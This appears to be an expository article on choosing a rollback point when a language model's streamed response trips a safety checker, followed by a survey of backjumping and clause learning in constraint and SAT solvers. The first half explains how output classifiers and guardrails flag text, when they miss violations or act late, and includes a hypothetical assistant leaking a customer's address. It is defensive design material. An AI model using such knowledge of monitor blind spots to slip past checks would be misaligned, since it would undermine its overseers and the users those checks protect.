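# Where to backtrack when a generated response violates a safety constraint

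## Generating text, checking it and going back

Backtracking, in text generation, means erasing part of what a language model has already written and having it continue from an earlier point. When a chatbot's unfinished answer breaks a safety rule, the software that runs the chatbot can erase some of the answer, ideally before anyone has read it. That software needs a point to return to, and it may also need a record of the erased attempt so that the next one doesn't fail the same way. Programs that solve scheduling and logic problems met both needs decades ago. One of their methods is backjumping, which means returning directly to a choice that contributed to the failure. Whether such methods suit prose depends on how language models write and how other programs check the writing.

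### How a language model writes

A language model writes in tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of one. It starts from a prefix, meaning the prompt and the response up to some position, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from this distribution and adds it to the prefix, and the model computes a new distribution from the longer text. The loop runs until the model produces a token that marks the end. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, write the step as

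$$y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the user's query, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the response tokens before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step probabilities.

Each token a model generates depends on all the earlier ones, including those that came up by chance, so an unlikely opening influences the rest of the response as much as a likely one. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* that a model that has written something partly unsafe tends to continue in the same vein. They also note that ordinary generation has no step for removing a token. The surrounding software has to remove tokens, or developers have to train the model to signal when to remove them. The software can easily do this by cutting the text at some position and feeding the shorter prefix back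 in. But the erased tokens leave no trace in the model, so it computes the same distribution from that prefix as it did the first time.

Suppose that a shop runs a support assistant which may discuss orders but must not disclose a customer's home address. Someone writes in and asks what the shop has on file. The response runs like this:

| Tokens | Content |
|---|---|
| 1–9 | A greeting |
| 10–18 | A promise to list all the account details |
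| 19–31 | The account's opening date and the latest order |
| 32–35 | The customer's home address |

A checker is any rule, program or model that judges whether a whole or partial response violates a constraint. Here, a checker flags the response at token 35. Tokens 32 to 35 are the violating span, the tokens that themselves break the rule. The promise to list everything breaks no rule, but it makes the address a natural next item.

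### Constraints and checkers

Formally, a constraint is a set of permitted texts. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines constrained generation as producing a text from that set to which the model assigns nonzero probability. For most safety rules, nobody can write the set down, so in practice the permitted texts are the ones the checker accepts.

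The simplest constraint is a banned string or pattern. The shop could load the customer's address from its database and search each response for it. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, describes a matcher in production use that blocks a response once two specified patterns have both occurred in it. The matcher reads the text chunk by chunk, and at every chunk boundary it gives the same result as a fresh search of all the text so far. Frost stresses that this guarantee covers only the listed patterns. A search for the address could miss a version with the house number spelled out, or a description of the house as the one opposite the station.

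Many assistants can also call tools, such as a database query or an email program, and a constraint may then concern the order of calls. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, implement a rule of this type. Once a session has read data, any call that could send data out needs approval, unless every destination is on a list of permitted ones. Looking up an address needs no approval, nor does sending an email in a session that has read nothing, but sending an email after the lookup does unless all its recipients are on the list.

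To enforce constraints on what a text means, developers train classifiers to judge text against a written policy. The policy in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists the unauthorised disclosure of personal information as a violation, with an address as one example. That would roughly cover the shop's rule, although whether a disclosure is unauthorised can depend on facts outside the text, such as who is asking. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, Anthropic's output classifier scores a reply token by token as it streams and halts the reply when the score crosses a threshold. The same paper describes a two-stage check against biological misuse that OpenAI ran on GPT-5's thinking models. A fast classifier checks the topic first, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response.

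### Why the flag comes late

A banned pattern is detected late because it doesn't match until its last piece arrives. Classifiers are late because they may need more text to interpret a token. Token 32 in the shop's response is a house number, but on its own it could be a price or a quantity. Yu and colleagues compare checking after every token, after every sentence and once at the end. Checking every token allows the earliest intervention, but the classifier has to judge fragments that carry too little meaning. Checking at the end provides the full context but comes too late to prevent a violation.

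The way training data is labeled adds to the delay. To train a classifier that judges each token as it appears, the Qwen Team had to find the token at which each unsafe response in its data turned unsafe. The team had several language models continue every prefix of a response, and counted a prefix as unsafe if at least 85% of the resulting responses were judged unsafe or controversial. Another model then judged the prefix alone, under instructions not to predict what would follow. The team placed the boundary at the first token where the prefix was unsafe by both tests.

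Under that procedure, the second test would clear the promise in the shop's response even if nearly every continuation from token 18 led to the address, because a promise discloses nothing. A classifier trained on such labels learns to flag the address. That is a sensible target for stopping a response, but the count from the first test looks more useful for choosing where to return to. The labels discard that count wherever the text is not yet unsafe.

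Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train a checker on that kind of forecast instead. For a given prefix they sample $M$ continuations, have a judge score each finished response $r_m$ for harm between 0 and 1, and take the average as the training target:

$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{harm}(r_m)$$

Their example is a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". A checker that looks only for violations already in the text may pass it, because no instruction has appeared yet. A checker that forecasts violations gives it a high risk score if the likely continuations are harmful.

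A checker that scores partial responses by their prospects is a process verifier. Botta and colleagues use a stricter definition than a forecast, in which an idealised verifier accepts a prefix if and only if at least one continuation satisfies the constraint. Such a verifier hardly helps with a rule like the shop's. After the promise, and arguably even after the house number, the response could still turn into an apology and end there, so the verifier would go on accepting until the disclosure had happened. Compliant continuations exist at both token 9 and token 18, but they differ in how probable they are.

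### Missed violations and false alarms

A checker can miss a violation or raise a false alarm on safe text, and most designs let the operator trade one error for the other. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, stop a response only after their monitor has judged some number $k$ of its tokens harmful. A larger $k$ means fewer false alarms but more missed violations and more harmful text before the stop. The token-by-token classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* flags a response only after judging two tokens in a row unsafe. If such a checker first judged token 34 of the shop's response unsafe, it would flag the response at token 35 at the earliest. Changing the training data can also reduce false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes retraining Anthropic's system with added categories of harmless text that an earlier version blocked too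 often.

Exact checkers can also be wrong, at least about unfinished text. Frost gives the example of a pattern that matches the whole word "cat". It matches when the text so far ends in "cat", but stops matching if the next chunk begins with "s". In that case, a system that acts on the first match has reacted to a word the model was not writing.

For rollback, the timing of a flag matters as well as its correctness. Kavumba and colleagues count a flag as on time if it comes by the end of the sentence in which the violation begins, and as late after that. A system that always erases the last four tokens removes the whole address if the flag comes at token 35, but none of it if the flag comes at token 40. A false alarm makes the system erase good text, and the user has to wait while the model writes a replacement that may be no better.

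### What a system can do after a flag

The simplest option is to stop generating. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* explains that when a classifier interrupts a reply, the service ends the text where it stands and returns a refusal code but no message for the user, so the developer has to supply one. Other services supply the message themselves. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists a block, which replaces the content with a set message, and a mask, which replaces a personal detail with a tag. A mask might be enough for a single address in an otherwise useful answer, but it is less useful when the problem runs through the whole response.

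A system can also restart the response from the beginning. In the simplest version, which Botta and colleagues call rejection sampling, the model writes a complete response, a checker judges it, and the process repeats until a response passes. Zhang and colleagues train the model to trigger a restart by producing a special reset token. Their software removes everything before that token from what the user receives, but the failed text stays in the model's context while it writes the second attempt.

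Partial erasure, which lies between masking and restarting, removes one token, a sentence or a fixed number of tokens and keeps what came before. Finally, the model can continue with a correction. Zhang and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, who trained models to change course after an unsafe passage without deleting it. A correction can repair bad advice or withdraw an insult, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address that a stranger can already see.

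### What a system cannot take back

Erasing text protects people only if nobody has read it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In synchronous mode, the service holds each chunk until the scan finishes, which delays the reply. In asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk at once and scans in the background, so a user may read offending text before the service blocks the rest. Kavumba and colleagues call the time between display and blocking an exposure window. If the shop's assistant displayed each token as it came, the reader would already have seen tokens 32 to 34 by the time the violation was flagged, and holding back token 35 might hide only the end of the address. Some systems avoid this by keeping new text in a hidden buffer until it passes the check.

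Actions are harder to retract than words. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate a model's context, which software can always cut back, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. They sort actions into four classes:

- actions that change nothing, such as reading a file
- reversible actions, such as creating a file that the system can delete again
- compensable actions, such as sending an email that a second email can correct
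- irreversible actions, such as a settled payment

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, it must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A disclosed address fails the last condition however good the backups are. If rollback erases text containing a tool call, the model continues from a context with no record of the call and may well make it again.

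Developers who use a model through an API can resume from a chosen token only if the API accepts a partly written response and continues it, a feature Anthropic calls prefill. Some Anthropic models do not support prefill and return an error. With those models, developers can drop a whole turn of the conversation but cannot have the model continue from a token partway through a response.

### Where to return and what to record

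Assume that the shop runs its own model, shows nothing until the whole response has passed, and has made no tool calls. Its software is then free to choose any rollback point, the position after which it erases the text and has the model write again. The number of tokens it erases is the rollback depth. Three points stand out:

| Rollback point | Rollback depth | What the model continues from |
|---|---|---|
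| Just before the address | 4 tokens | The prompt, the greeting, the promise and the harmless details |
| Just before the promise | 26 tokens | The prompt and the greeting |
| The start | 35 tokens | The prompt |

Going back only to token 31 saves the most work, but it leaves the promise in place, and the model draws its next token from the same distribution that led to the address. If the software always picks the most probable token, it will produce the same address again. If it samples, another attempt may turn out differently. For illustration, if 70% of continuations from token 31 disclosed the address, three further attempts would all disclose it about a third of the time. Going back to token 9 removes the promise but discards 22 more tokens, and the model may make the promise again. Going back to the start also discards the greeting, which was probably harmless, and still leaves the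 cause in place if it lies in the wording of the user's request.

So the system has to decide where to return using a flag that marks only where the violation became apparent. It must also decide what to record of the failed attempt. Current practice differs even on whether the model should still see the failed text. Zhang and colleagues leave it in the context because they think it can help the model write a safer response. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase a refused turn or to clear the history, and warns that continuing without a reset leads to more refusals. The system could instead record only what to avoid, but it is hard to decide how broad that ban should be. Banning the four address tokens still lets the model give the same address in other words, while banning a promise to list the account details also rules out responses that list them without the address.

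## How constraint solvers choose where to return

Scheduling and logic solvers also build an answer one choice at a time, and they too can reach a point where no next choice works and an earlier one has to change. The simplest rule is to change the latest choice. Since the 1970s, researchers have developed rules for first working out which choices caused the failure. But later experiments showed that a solver that goes back a long way can throw away a lot of good work.

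### Constraint satisfaction and satisfiability

A constraint satisfaction problem has variables $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a finite set of possible values for each, and a set of constraints. *Dynamic Backtracking* (Ginsberg, 1993) defines a constraint as a group of variables and the combinations of values they may take. A solution gives every variable a value so that all the constraints hold.

Scheduling a small conference is a problem of this kind. Suppose that the variables are five talks with these possible start times:

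| Talk | Possible start times |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00, 11:00 |
| 2 | 14:00, 15:00, 16:00 |
| 3 | 9:00, 10:00 |
| 4 | 14:00, 15:00, 16:00 |
| 5 | 9:00, 10:00 |

Talks 1, 3 and 5 have the same speaker, so no two of them can start at the same time. Talks 4 and 5 need the same projector, so they can't start together either. The available times already keep talks 4 and 5 apart, but the rule is still part of the problem.

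Satisfiability, or SAT, is the special case in which every variable is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a group of literals joined by "or", at least one of which must be true. A formula is a collection of clauses that must all be true. A complete SAT solver either finds an assignment that makes the formula true or proves that none exists. Shaw and Meel write in *Designing New Phase Selection Heuristics* that modern solvers can handle problems with millions of variables.

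### Undoing the latest choice

Chronological backtracking always undoes the most recent choice first. *Hybrid Algorithms for the Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (Prosser, 1993) describes a version in which the solver assigns variables in a fixed order and checks each new value against the earlier ones. If no value of the current variable passes, the solver returns to the variable immediately before it, crosses off that variable's value and tries the next. It also restores the crossed-off values of the variable it just left, since they may work with the earlier variable's new value.

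In the conference example, the solver puts talk 1 at 9:00, talk 2 at 14:00, talk 3 at 10:00 and talk 4 at 14:00. Talk 5 then has no time left, because talk 1 occupies 9:00 and talk 3 occupies 10:00. The solver moves talk 4 to 15:00 and then to 16:00, and talk 5 fails both times for the same reason. Talk 3 has no other time, so the solver moves talk 2 and tries every time for talk 4 again. It reaches the same dead end nine times, once for each combination of times for talks 2 and 4. After the ninth, it moves talk 1 to 11:00, which lets talk 3 start at 9:00 and talk 5 at 10:00.

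Researchers call this repetition thrashing, a term that Prosser credits to Mackworth. It happens because the solver assumes that the latest choice caused the failure, an assumption Prosser describes as naive. The number of repeats grows quickly with the number of irrelevant choices. With ten talks like 2 and 4 in between, each with three possible times, the solver would hit the same dead end $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ times.

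### Returning to a choice that took part

Ginsberg traces one of the first remedies to Stallman and Sussman, who introduced dependency-directed backtracking in 1977. Their program analysed electronic circuits and stored a justification with every fact it deduced, listing the rule and the earlier facts it had used. When it reached a contradiction, it could follow the justifications back to the assumptions that caused it and change one of them. Keeping these records takes computation, which Gaschnig's backjumping (1979) avoids by estimating the return point from much less information.

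Prosser explains that Gaschnig's solver checks each of a variable's values against the earlier variables in order, stopping at the first clash. For each variable, it stores one number identifying the latest earlier variable that any of these checks reached. If every value fails, no variable after that one caused a failure, so the solver can return directly to it. For talk 5, the 9:00 slot clashes with talk 1, while the 10:00 slot is compatible with talks 1 and 2 but clashes with talk 3. The solver therefore returns to talk 3 and skips talk 4.

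Talk 3 has no time left either, but the solver now goes back only to talk 2, the one immediately before, even though moving talk 2 can't help. When the solver placed talk 3 earlier, it checked the chosen time against every earlier talk, so the stored number points to talk 2. In general, the solver jumps once from a dead end and then goes back one step at a time.

Prosser shows that a solver can skip solutions if it records the latest variable that a check *failed* against. Suppose that a solver assigns P, Q, R and S in that order. Q and R between them rule out every value of S, and P rules out the remaining values of R. The solver would return from S to R, find no values left to try, and jump to P, skipping Q even though a different value for Q might have left a value for S.

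Dechter's graph-based backjumping (1990) chooses where to return based on which variables share a constraint. When no value works for a variable, the solver returns to the latest earlier variable that shares a constraint with it. If that variable has no values left, the solver moves on to the latest earlier variable that shares a constraint with either of the two. In the conference example, the solver returns from talk 5 to talk 4 because they share a projector. None of the three times for talk 4 works, so the solver returns to talk 3 and then to talk 1, skipping talk 2, which shares no constraint with the others.

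Prosser's own method, conflict-directed backjumping, keeps a conflict set for each variable. This contains the earlier variables whose values clashed with one of its own. The conflict set of talk 5 is $\{1, 3\}$, so the solver returns to talk 3, the latest member. It also passes the rest of the set up to talk 3. If $i$ is the stuck variable and $h$ is the latest member of its conflict set, the update is

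$$\mathrm{conf}(h) \leftarrow \bigl(\mathrm{conf}(h) \cup \mathrm{conf}(i)\bigr) \setminus \{h\}$$

Talk 3 already has talk 1 in its conflict set, because talk 1 ruled out 9:00. Merging in the set from talk 5 and removing talk 3 itself leaves $\{1\}$. As talk 3 has no other time, the solver goes directly to talk 1. The table compares the four rules on this example:

| Return rule | Talks the solver returns to, in order | Dead ends at talk 5 before talk 1 moves |
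|---|---|---|
| Chronological backtracking | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 9 |
| Gaschnig's backjumping | 3, 2, 1 | 3 |
| Graph-based backjumping | 4, 3, 1 | 3 |
| Conflict-directed backjumping | 3, 1 | 1 |

### Why the jump loses no solution

A jump back to $h$, the latest variable in the conflict set, skips many untried combinations, so it needs a proof that none of them is a solution. The current values of the variables in the conflict set rule out every value of the stuck variable $i$, so no solution can contain all of those current values together. Every combination that the solver skips keeps the current values of $h$ and all the variables before it. It therefore contains all of the conflict set's current values and can't be a solution.

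The same reasoning covers the next jump. Suppose $h$ has no values left. Earlier variables ruled out some of its values directly, and dead ends at later variables ruled out the rest. The update formula combines the variables responsible for both and removes $h$. The resulting set contains only earlier variables, and as long as they keep their current values, $h$ can't take any value. If such a set is empty, the problem has no solution.

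The proof holds only if the solver has ruled out every value of the stuck variable and the conflict set includes enough variables to explain why. Including unnecessary variables, such as the projector in Dechter's method, is safe and can only shorten the jump. Leaving out a necessary one can make the solver miss a solution. So can jumping back past the latest variable in the set, because that variable may have untried values that would have worked. For example, if talk 3 could also have started at 12:00, moving it there would have solved the problem without changing talk 1.

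Ginsberg proves that backjumping always finds a solution if there is one and visits fewer partial assignments than chronological search. How much it saves depends on how long failures take to show up. Prosser tested nine algorithms on 450 versions of the zebra problem, a well-known logic puzzle, and the best by far combined conflict-directed backjumping with forward checking. After each choice, forward checking removes the values of later variables that conflict with that choice. In the conference example, the solver would find that talk 5 had no time left as soon as it scheduled talk 3 at 10:00, before scheduling talk 4.

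Stronger look-ahead can leave fewer choices for a backjump to skip. A solver that maintains arc consistency keeps removing values that have no compatible value in some connected variable. With talk 1 at 9:00, talks 3 and 5 would both have only 10:00 left, so the solver would detect the failure immediately and the latest choice would be the right one to change. *Backtracking Search Algorithms*, a chapter in a handbook of constraint programming, notes that stronger propagation and backjumping can make each other less effective. Bessière and Régin concluded that conflict-directed backjumping was useless to a solver that maintains arc consistency. *Conflict-Directed Backjumping Revisited* disputes this with experiments in which adding it to such a solver could still speed up the search by orders of magnitude, though its effects may be smaller. Backjumping is therefore most useful when the solver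 detects a failure long after the choice that caused it.

### How logic solvers analyse a conflict

A single choice in a SAT solver can have a long chain of consequences, and the solver has to trace a failure back through them. Most high-performance solvers do this with conflict-driven clause learning, which *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* describes as the dominant approach. Nadel (2022), in *Conflict-driven SAT Solving*, credits the method to the programs GRASP (Marques-Silva and Sakallah, 1996) and Chaff (Moskewicz and colleagues, 2001).

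The solver picks a variable and gives it a value, which is called a decision. Each decision opens a new decision level, starting from 1. The solver then looks for clauses in which every literal but one is false. The remaining literal must be true, so the solver adds it to the assignment, which may force further literals. This process is called unit propagation. If it makes every literal of some clause false, the solver has reached a conflict.

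Take a formula with four clauses, where $\lnot$ means "not" and $\lor$ means "or":

- C1: $\lnot a \lor b$
- C2: $\lnot e \lor f$
- C3: $\lnot f \lor \lnot b \lor g$
- C4: $\lnot f \lor \lnot b \lor \lnot g$

The solver sets $a$, $c$, $d$ and $e$ to true, in that order:

| Level | Decision | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$ is true | C1 forces $b$ to be true |
| 2 | $c$ is true | Nothing |
| 3 | $d$ is true | Nothing |
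| 4 | $e$ is true | C2 forces $f$ to be true, C3 then forces $g$ to be true, and C4 fails |

The solver finds the cause using an implication graph, which has a node for every literal it has made true and arrows to that node from the literals that forced it. Here arrows run from $a$ to $b$, from $e$ to $f$, from both $b$ and $f$ to $g$, and from $b$, $f$ and $g$ to the conflict. Nothing leads from $c$ or $d$ to the conflict, so they had no part in it.

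The solver next looks for a unique implication point, a node at the current level that lies on every path from that level's decision to the conflict. Both $e$ and $f$ qualify, but $g$ doesn't, because one path runs directly from $f$ to the conflict. The first unique implication point is $f$, the one closest to the conflict.

In practice, the solver finds it by resolution, which combines two clauses that contain opposite literals and drops those literals. It starts from the failed clause, C4, and combines it with C3, the clause that forced $g$. The result is

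$$\lnot f \lor \lnot b$$

Only one literal in this clause, $\lnot f$, belongs to level 4, so the solver stops and adds the clause to the formula as a learned clause. Combining it with C2 would have produced $\lnot e \lor \lnot b$, a weaker clause that only rules out $e$ together with $b$. The learned clause, with the help of C2, also rules out that pair, and it prevents any other clause from forcing $f$ while $b$ is true.

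The solver Chaff returns to the second-highest level among the variables in the learned clause. Here $f$ is at level 4 and $b$ is at level 1, so Chaff returns to level 1, keeps $a$ and $b$, and erases all later assignments, including $c$ and $d$. The learned clause now forces $f$ to be false, and C2 then forces $e$ to be false. All four clauses then hold, whatever values $c$, $d$ and $g$ take.

The learned clause removes no solutions, because it follows from C3 and C4 and every solution of the original formula therefore satisfies it. The return itself rules nothing out, so the solver can make $c$ and $d$ true again at the next opportunity, and often nothing favors a different choice.

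### Two choices of level

In this example, Chaff backtracks further than it needs to. Decisions $a$ and $e$ caused the conflict, and undoing $e$ alone would have been enough. Conflict-directed backjumping would have undone only $e$, the later decision. Nadel explains that the learned clause forces its new literal at any level from the second-highest level in the clause up to the one just below the conflict, which here means level 1, 2 or 3. *From Total Assignment Enumeration to Modern SAT Solver* (2011) describes the far jump as going to the earliest point at which all the other literals in the clause are still false.

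GRASP returns to the level just below the conflict, so it would keep $c$ and $d$. It can also jump, but at a different stage. Nadel gives an example in which GRASP meets a conflict at level 5, returns to level 4 and sets $f$ to false. This causes a new conflict whose latest cause is at level 3. GRASP goes to level 3, analyses the new conflict, and then goes to level 2. Chaff handles the same two conflicts by jumping from level 5 to level 3 and then to level 1.

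The terminology can mislead, because GRASP's designers called their jump non-chronological backtracking, while more recent papers call GRASP's one-level return chronological and reserve "non-chronological" for Chaff's rule. Under either rule, the learned clause prevents the solver from repeating the same mistake, but the rules differ in how much of the old assignment they keep.

The far return keeps the assignment in order, which many of the shortcuts that make propagation fast rely on. In the example, $f$ must be false because of $b$ alone, which is at level 1. Chaff goes back to level 1 before recording this, so each value is stored at a level where its causes are already in place. A solver that stays at level 3 has to add a level 1 consequence after choices from levels 2 and 3.

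### What a far return throws away

Ginsberg objects that backjumping can return to the right place and still erase work unnecessarily. For example, suppose a solver is colouring a map of the United States so that no two neighbouring states match. It colours the states along the Mississippi, then some western states ending with Arizona, then the whole of the east. When it returns to the west, it gets stuck on Nevada. Chronological backtracking would start changing colours in the east, which can't help. Backjumping returns directly to Arizona, but it erases the eastern colours because the solver chose them after Arizona's. The solver may then have to find the same eastern colouring repeatedly.

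Ginsberg's alternative, dynamic backtracking, changes the earlier choice and keeps the later ones. The solver stores which variables caused it to rule out each value. When it returns to a variable, it removes that variable's value, leaves the other values in place, and deletes only the stored reasons that depend on the old value. In the conference example, it would move talk 1 to 11:00 and leave talks 2 and 4 where they were.

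Ginsberg tested dynamic backtracking by having a program fill 19 crossword grids, from 2 by 2 to 13 by 13, with 100 attempts per grid and at most 1,000 backtracks per attempt. Dynamic backtracking succeeded more often than backjumping on six grids and never less often. On one grid it succeeded 99 times and backjumping 14 times, and on the hardest it succeeded 10 times while backjumping always failed. In other experiments, however, dynamic backtracking was sometimes slower, by a factor of about four in the worst case. Ginsberg attributes this to the values it keeps, which can restrict the new choice. Erasing the later work is better when the solver could easily redo it.

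Dynamic backtracking can change an early choice without erasing the later ones, but it can loop forever if it is free to change any member of the conflict set. Ginsberg gives an example with three variables, $x$, $y$ and $z$, in which every pair of values for $x$ and $y$ leaves no value for $z$. The solver starts with $x$ and $y$ at 0, fails, and changes $y$ to 1. It fails again and changes $x$ to 1. Its reason for rejecting $y = 0$ no longer applies, so it deletes that reason. After another failure it changes $y$ back to 0, and it can then return to the starting pair and repeat the cycle. Always changing the latest member of the conflict set prevents this, although Ginsberg found such loops extremely rare in practice.

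Even if the solver could avoid the loops in some other way, it would still have to decide which choice to change. Ginsberg lists several considerations. Recent choices tend to appear in fewer of the stored reasons, so changing one preserves more of those reasons. A choice with many untried values offers more ways forward. A variable that shares a constraint with the stuck one also looks more promising than one that affects it indirectly. Ginsberg writes of having "no idea" how to weigh these considerations against each other.

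### The return of one-level backtracking

Chaff's rule was standard in SAT solvers for well over a decade. *Chronological Backtracking* (Nadel and Ryvchin, 2018) argued that it doesn't always help. Adding a one-level return improved both Maple_LCM_Dist, which had won the most recent SAT Competition, and Open-WBO, which had won a competition for a related optimisation problem. A version of Maple_LCM_Dist with this change won the SAT Competition in 2018, and a later version won the SAT Race in 2019. The comparison within each solver is better evidence than the wins, since competing programs differ in many other ways.

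Shaw and Meel explain that under the new rule, the solver still calculates the usual return level. If that level is further away than a chosen threshold, the solver goes back one level instead. Otherwise, it makes the full jump.

The main argument for backtracking only one level is that a far jump can destroy useful work. A large formula may contain parts that have little to do with each other, and when a conflict arises in one part, a far jump may discard good values the solver has already found for another. The solver may then have to find those values again, and repeating the deductions is slow because unit propagation takes 80 to 90% of a solver's running time by Nadel's estimate. *Chronological vs Non Chronological Backtracking in SMT* (Coutelier, 2023) reports that one-level backtracking does particularly well on formulas that have a solution. A plausible reason is that an almost complete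 assignment for such a formula may need only small repairs.

Solvers already had a partial remedy called phase saving, which stores the last value of each variable before erasing it and uses that value when the solver next decides on the variable. Shaw and Meel tested how much this helps after each kind of return. They ran a solver on 400 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for each:

| Values chosen after a full return | Values chosen after a one-level return | Formulas solved |
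|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 222 |
| Saved | Random | 239 |
| Saved | Saved | 237 |

The solver finished 17 more formulas when it used saved values after full returns, which suggests that those returns erase useful work. After one-level returns, saved values did no better than random ones, perhaps because these returns erase too little for the saved values to matter.

One-level backtracking also makes solvers harder to build. If the solver in the worked example returned only to level 3, it would have to record $f$ being false as a consequence of level 1. If it recorded the deduction at level 3 instead, it would erase the deduction on leaving that level, even though the deduction would still follow from what remained. *Lazy Reimplication in Chronological Backtracking* (Coutelier, Fleury and Kovács, 2025) presents a procedure for handling implications recorded at too high a level.

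Many solvers now use both rules. Nadel lists Kissat and CryptoMiniSat among those that alternate between them, while CaDiCaL can return to the level that contains the variable with the highest score. Even so, *Generalizing CDCL with Graph Backtracking* (2026) describes far jumps as the standard in most leading solvers. The results support limiting the longest jumps more than giving up jumps altogether.

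### Looking for early mistakes

Limited discrepancy search, which Harvey and Ginsberg proposed in 1995, decides where to return using an assumption about where mistakes are likely, whereas the rules so far start from a particular failure. Many solvers use a heuristic, a rule of thumb that ranks the options at each choice. Harvey and Ginsberg assumed that a good heuristic makes only a few mistakes on the way to a solution. They also expected it to be least reliable near the beginning, when the solver has made few choices that could guide it.

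Chronological backtracking handles early mistakes badly, because it tries everything that could follow a wrong first choice before it changes that choice. Limited discrepancy search first takes the heuristic's top option at every choice. If that fails, it tries the paths that depart from the heuristic once, then twice, and so on. Within each round, it tries the earliest departures first.

Suppose a problem has 20 choices with two options each, failures appear only at the end, and the heuristic is wrong about only the first choice. Chronological backtracking would try $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ complete paths before changing that choice. Limited discrepancy search would change it on the second path. If the single mistake could be anywhere, limited discrepancy search would need at most 21 different paths, one that follows the heuristic throughout and 20 that each depart from it once.

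The method needs only a ranking of the options, not a conflict set or an explanation of the failure. It therefore cannot prove that the paths it postpones are worse, and it does badly when the ranking heuristic is often wrong. If there is no solution, it must eventually try every path, and in its original form it tries many of them more than once.

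## How constraint solvers record failures

Backjumping gets a solver out of one dead end but doesn't stop the same combination of choices from coming up again. If the conference solver had scheduled another talk before talk 1 and later had to move that talk, it would try talk 1 at 9:00 again and fail in the same way. In *Learning While Searching in Constraint-Satisfaction-Problems*, Dechter (1986) studied a remedy in which the solver works out the reasons for each dead end and stores them as new constraints. Each new constraint records a nogood, which is a combination of choices that cannot be part of any solution. SAT solvers store nogoods as learned clauses.

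### Sound and general records

A nogood is sound if it excludes no solution, and it is more general the more failures it excludes. The five talks in the conference example have $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 = 72$ possible timetables, of which 18 satisfy every constraint. The solver's first dead end came with talk 1 at 9:00, talk 2 at 14:00, talk 3 at 10:00 and talk 4 at 14:00. It could record all or part of that:

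| Recorded combination | Timetables excluded | Solutions among them |
|---|---|---|
| All four choices | 2 | 0 |
| Talk 1 at 9:00 with talk 3 at 10:00 | 18 | 0 |
| Talk 1 at 9:00 | 36 | 0 |
| Talk 3 at 10:00 | 36 | 9 |

Recording all four choices wastes effort because, as Frost and Dechter (1994) point out in *Dead-end driven learning*, the search will never return to that exact state. The second record is the conflict set of talk 5, and it covers all nine dead ends that chronological backtracking ran into. The third follows once the solver has also found that talk 3 has no other time. The last record is as short as the third but unsound, because it leaves out talk 1 and therefore rules out half of the solutions. The shop's software had a similar choice between a ban that is too narrow and one that is too broad, but a constraint solver can prove which of its records are safe.

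The same counting works for clauses. A clause with $w$ literals, all on different variables, excludes $2^{n-w}$ of the $2^n$ assignments to $n$ variables, so each extra literal halves that number. The formula in the previous section has seven variables and 128 assignments. The learned clause, $\lnot f \lor \lnot b$, is sound and excludes the 32 assignments in which $f$ and $b$ are both true. Recording the whole failed assignment, in which all seven variables are true, would have excluded one assignment, and recording the four decisions would have excluded eight.

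The number of assignments a clause excludes is only a rough guide to how useful it is. The clause $\lnot a \lor \lnot e$, which is built from the two decisions responsible, also excludes 32 assignments. But it excludes only 8 of the 32 in which $f$ and $b$ are both true, while the learned clause, together with C1 and C2, excludes every assignment that $\lnot a \lor \lnot e$ does.

### How much of a failure to keep

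A dead end can have several sound explanations, and finding the shortest takes work. Frost and Dechter illustrate this with a variable that has three possible values and runs out of them after four earlier choices. The first choice rules out two of the values. The second rules out the remaining one, and so does the fourth. The third rules out nothing. They compare four ways of recording this:

- Graph-based learning records the choice for every earlier variable that shares a constraint with the stuck one, which here means all four.
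- Value-based learning drops choices that clash with none of the stuck variable's values, leaving the first, second and fourth.
- Jump-back learning stores the conflict set that backjumping has already put together, which contains the first and second.
- Deep learning finds every minimal explanation. It records the first choice with the second, and also the first with the fourth.

Frost and Dechter tested all four on random problems, with 100 problems in each class and the number of constraints set so that about half were solvable, which is where the hardest problems tend to be. These are the averages for problems with 50 variables and three values each:

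| Learning method | Choices per record | Dead ends | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,205 | 1.30 |
| Graph-based | 20.6 | 5,107 | 11.49 |
| Value-based | 13.6 | 4,512 | 9.91 |
| Jump-back | 4.6 | 437 | 0.37 |
| Deep | 4.2 | 333 | 44.79 |

Long records were worse than none and even increased the number of dead ends, perhaps because they added irrelevant choices to later conflict sets and so shortened the jumps. Deep learning led to the fewest dead ends, but finding every minimal explanation took far more time than it saved. Jump-back learning produced records almost as short with hardly any extra work, because the solver already needed the conflict set for its jump.

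The benefit depended heavily on how hard the problem was. In further tests, the solver always moved next to the variable with the fewest remaining values. With this ordering, it met so few dead ends on problems with fewer than 100 variables that jump-back learning made little difference. At 200 variables, with each constraint forbidding two ninths of the value pairs, learning cut the average time from 171 seconds to 22. For the 20 problems that had taken longest without it, the average fell from 1,107 seconds to 72. One problem with 300 variables took 47 hours without learning and less than a minute with it. When each constraint forbade only one ninth of the pairs, learning helped slightly at best and sometimes slowed the solver. Each earlier choice then rules out fewer values, so it takes more choices to explain a dead end.

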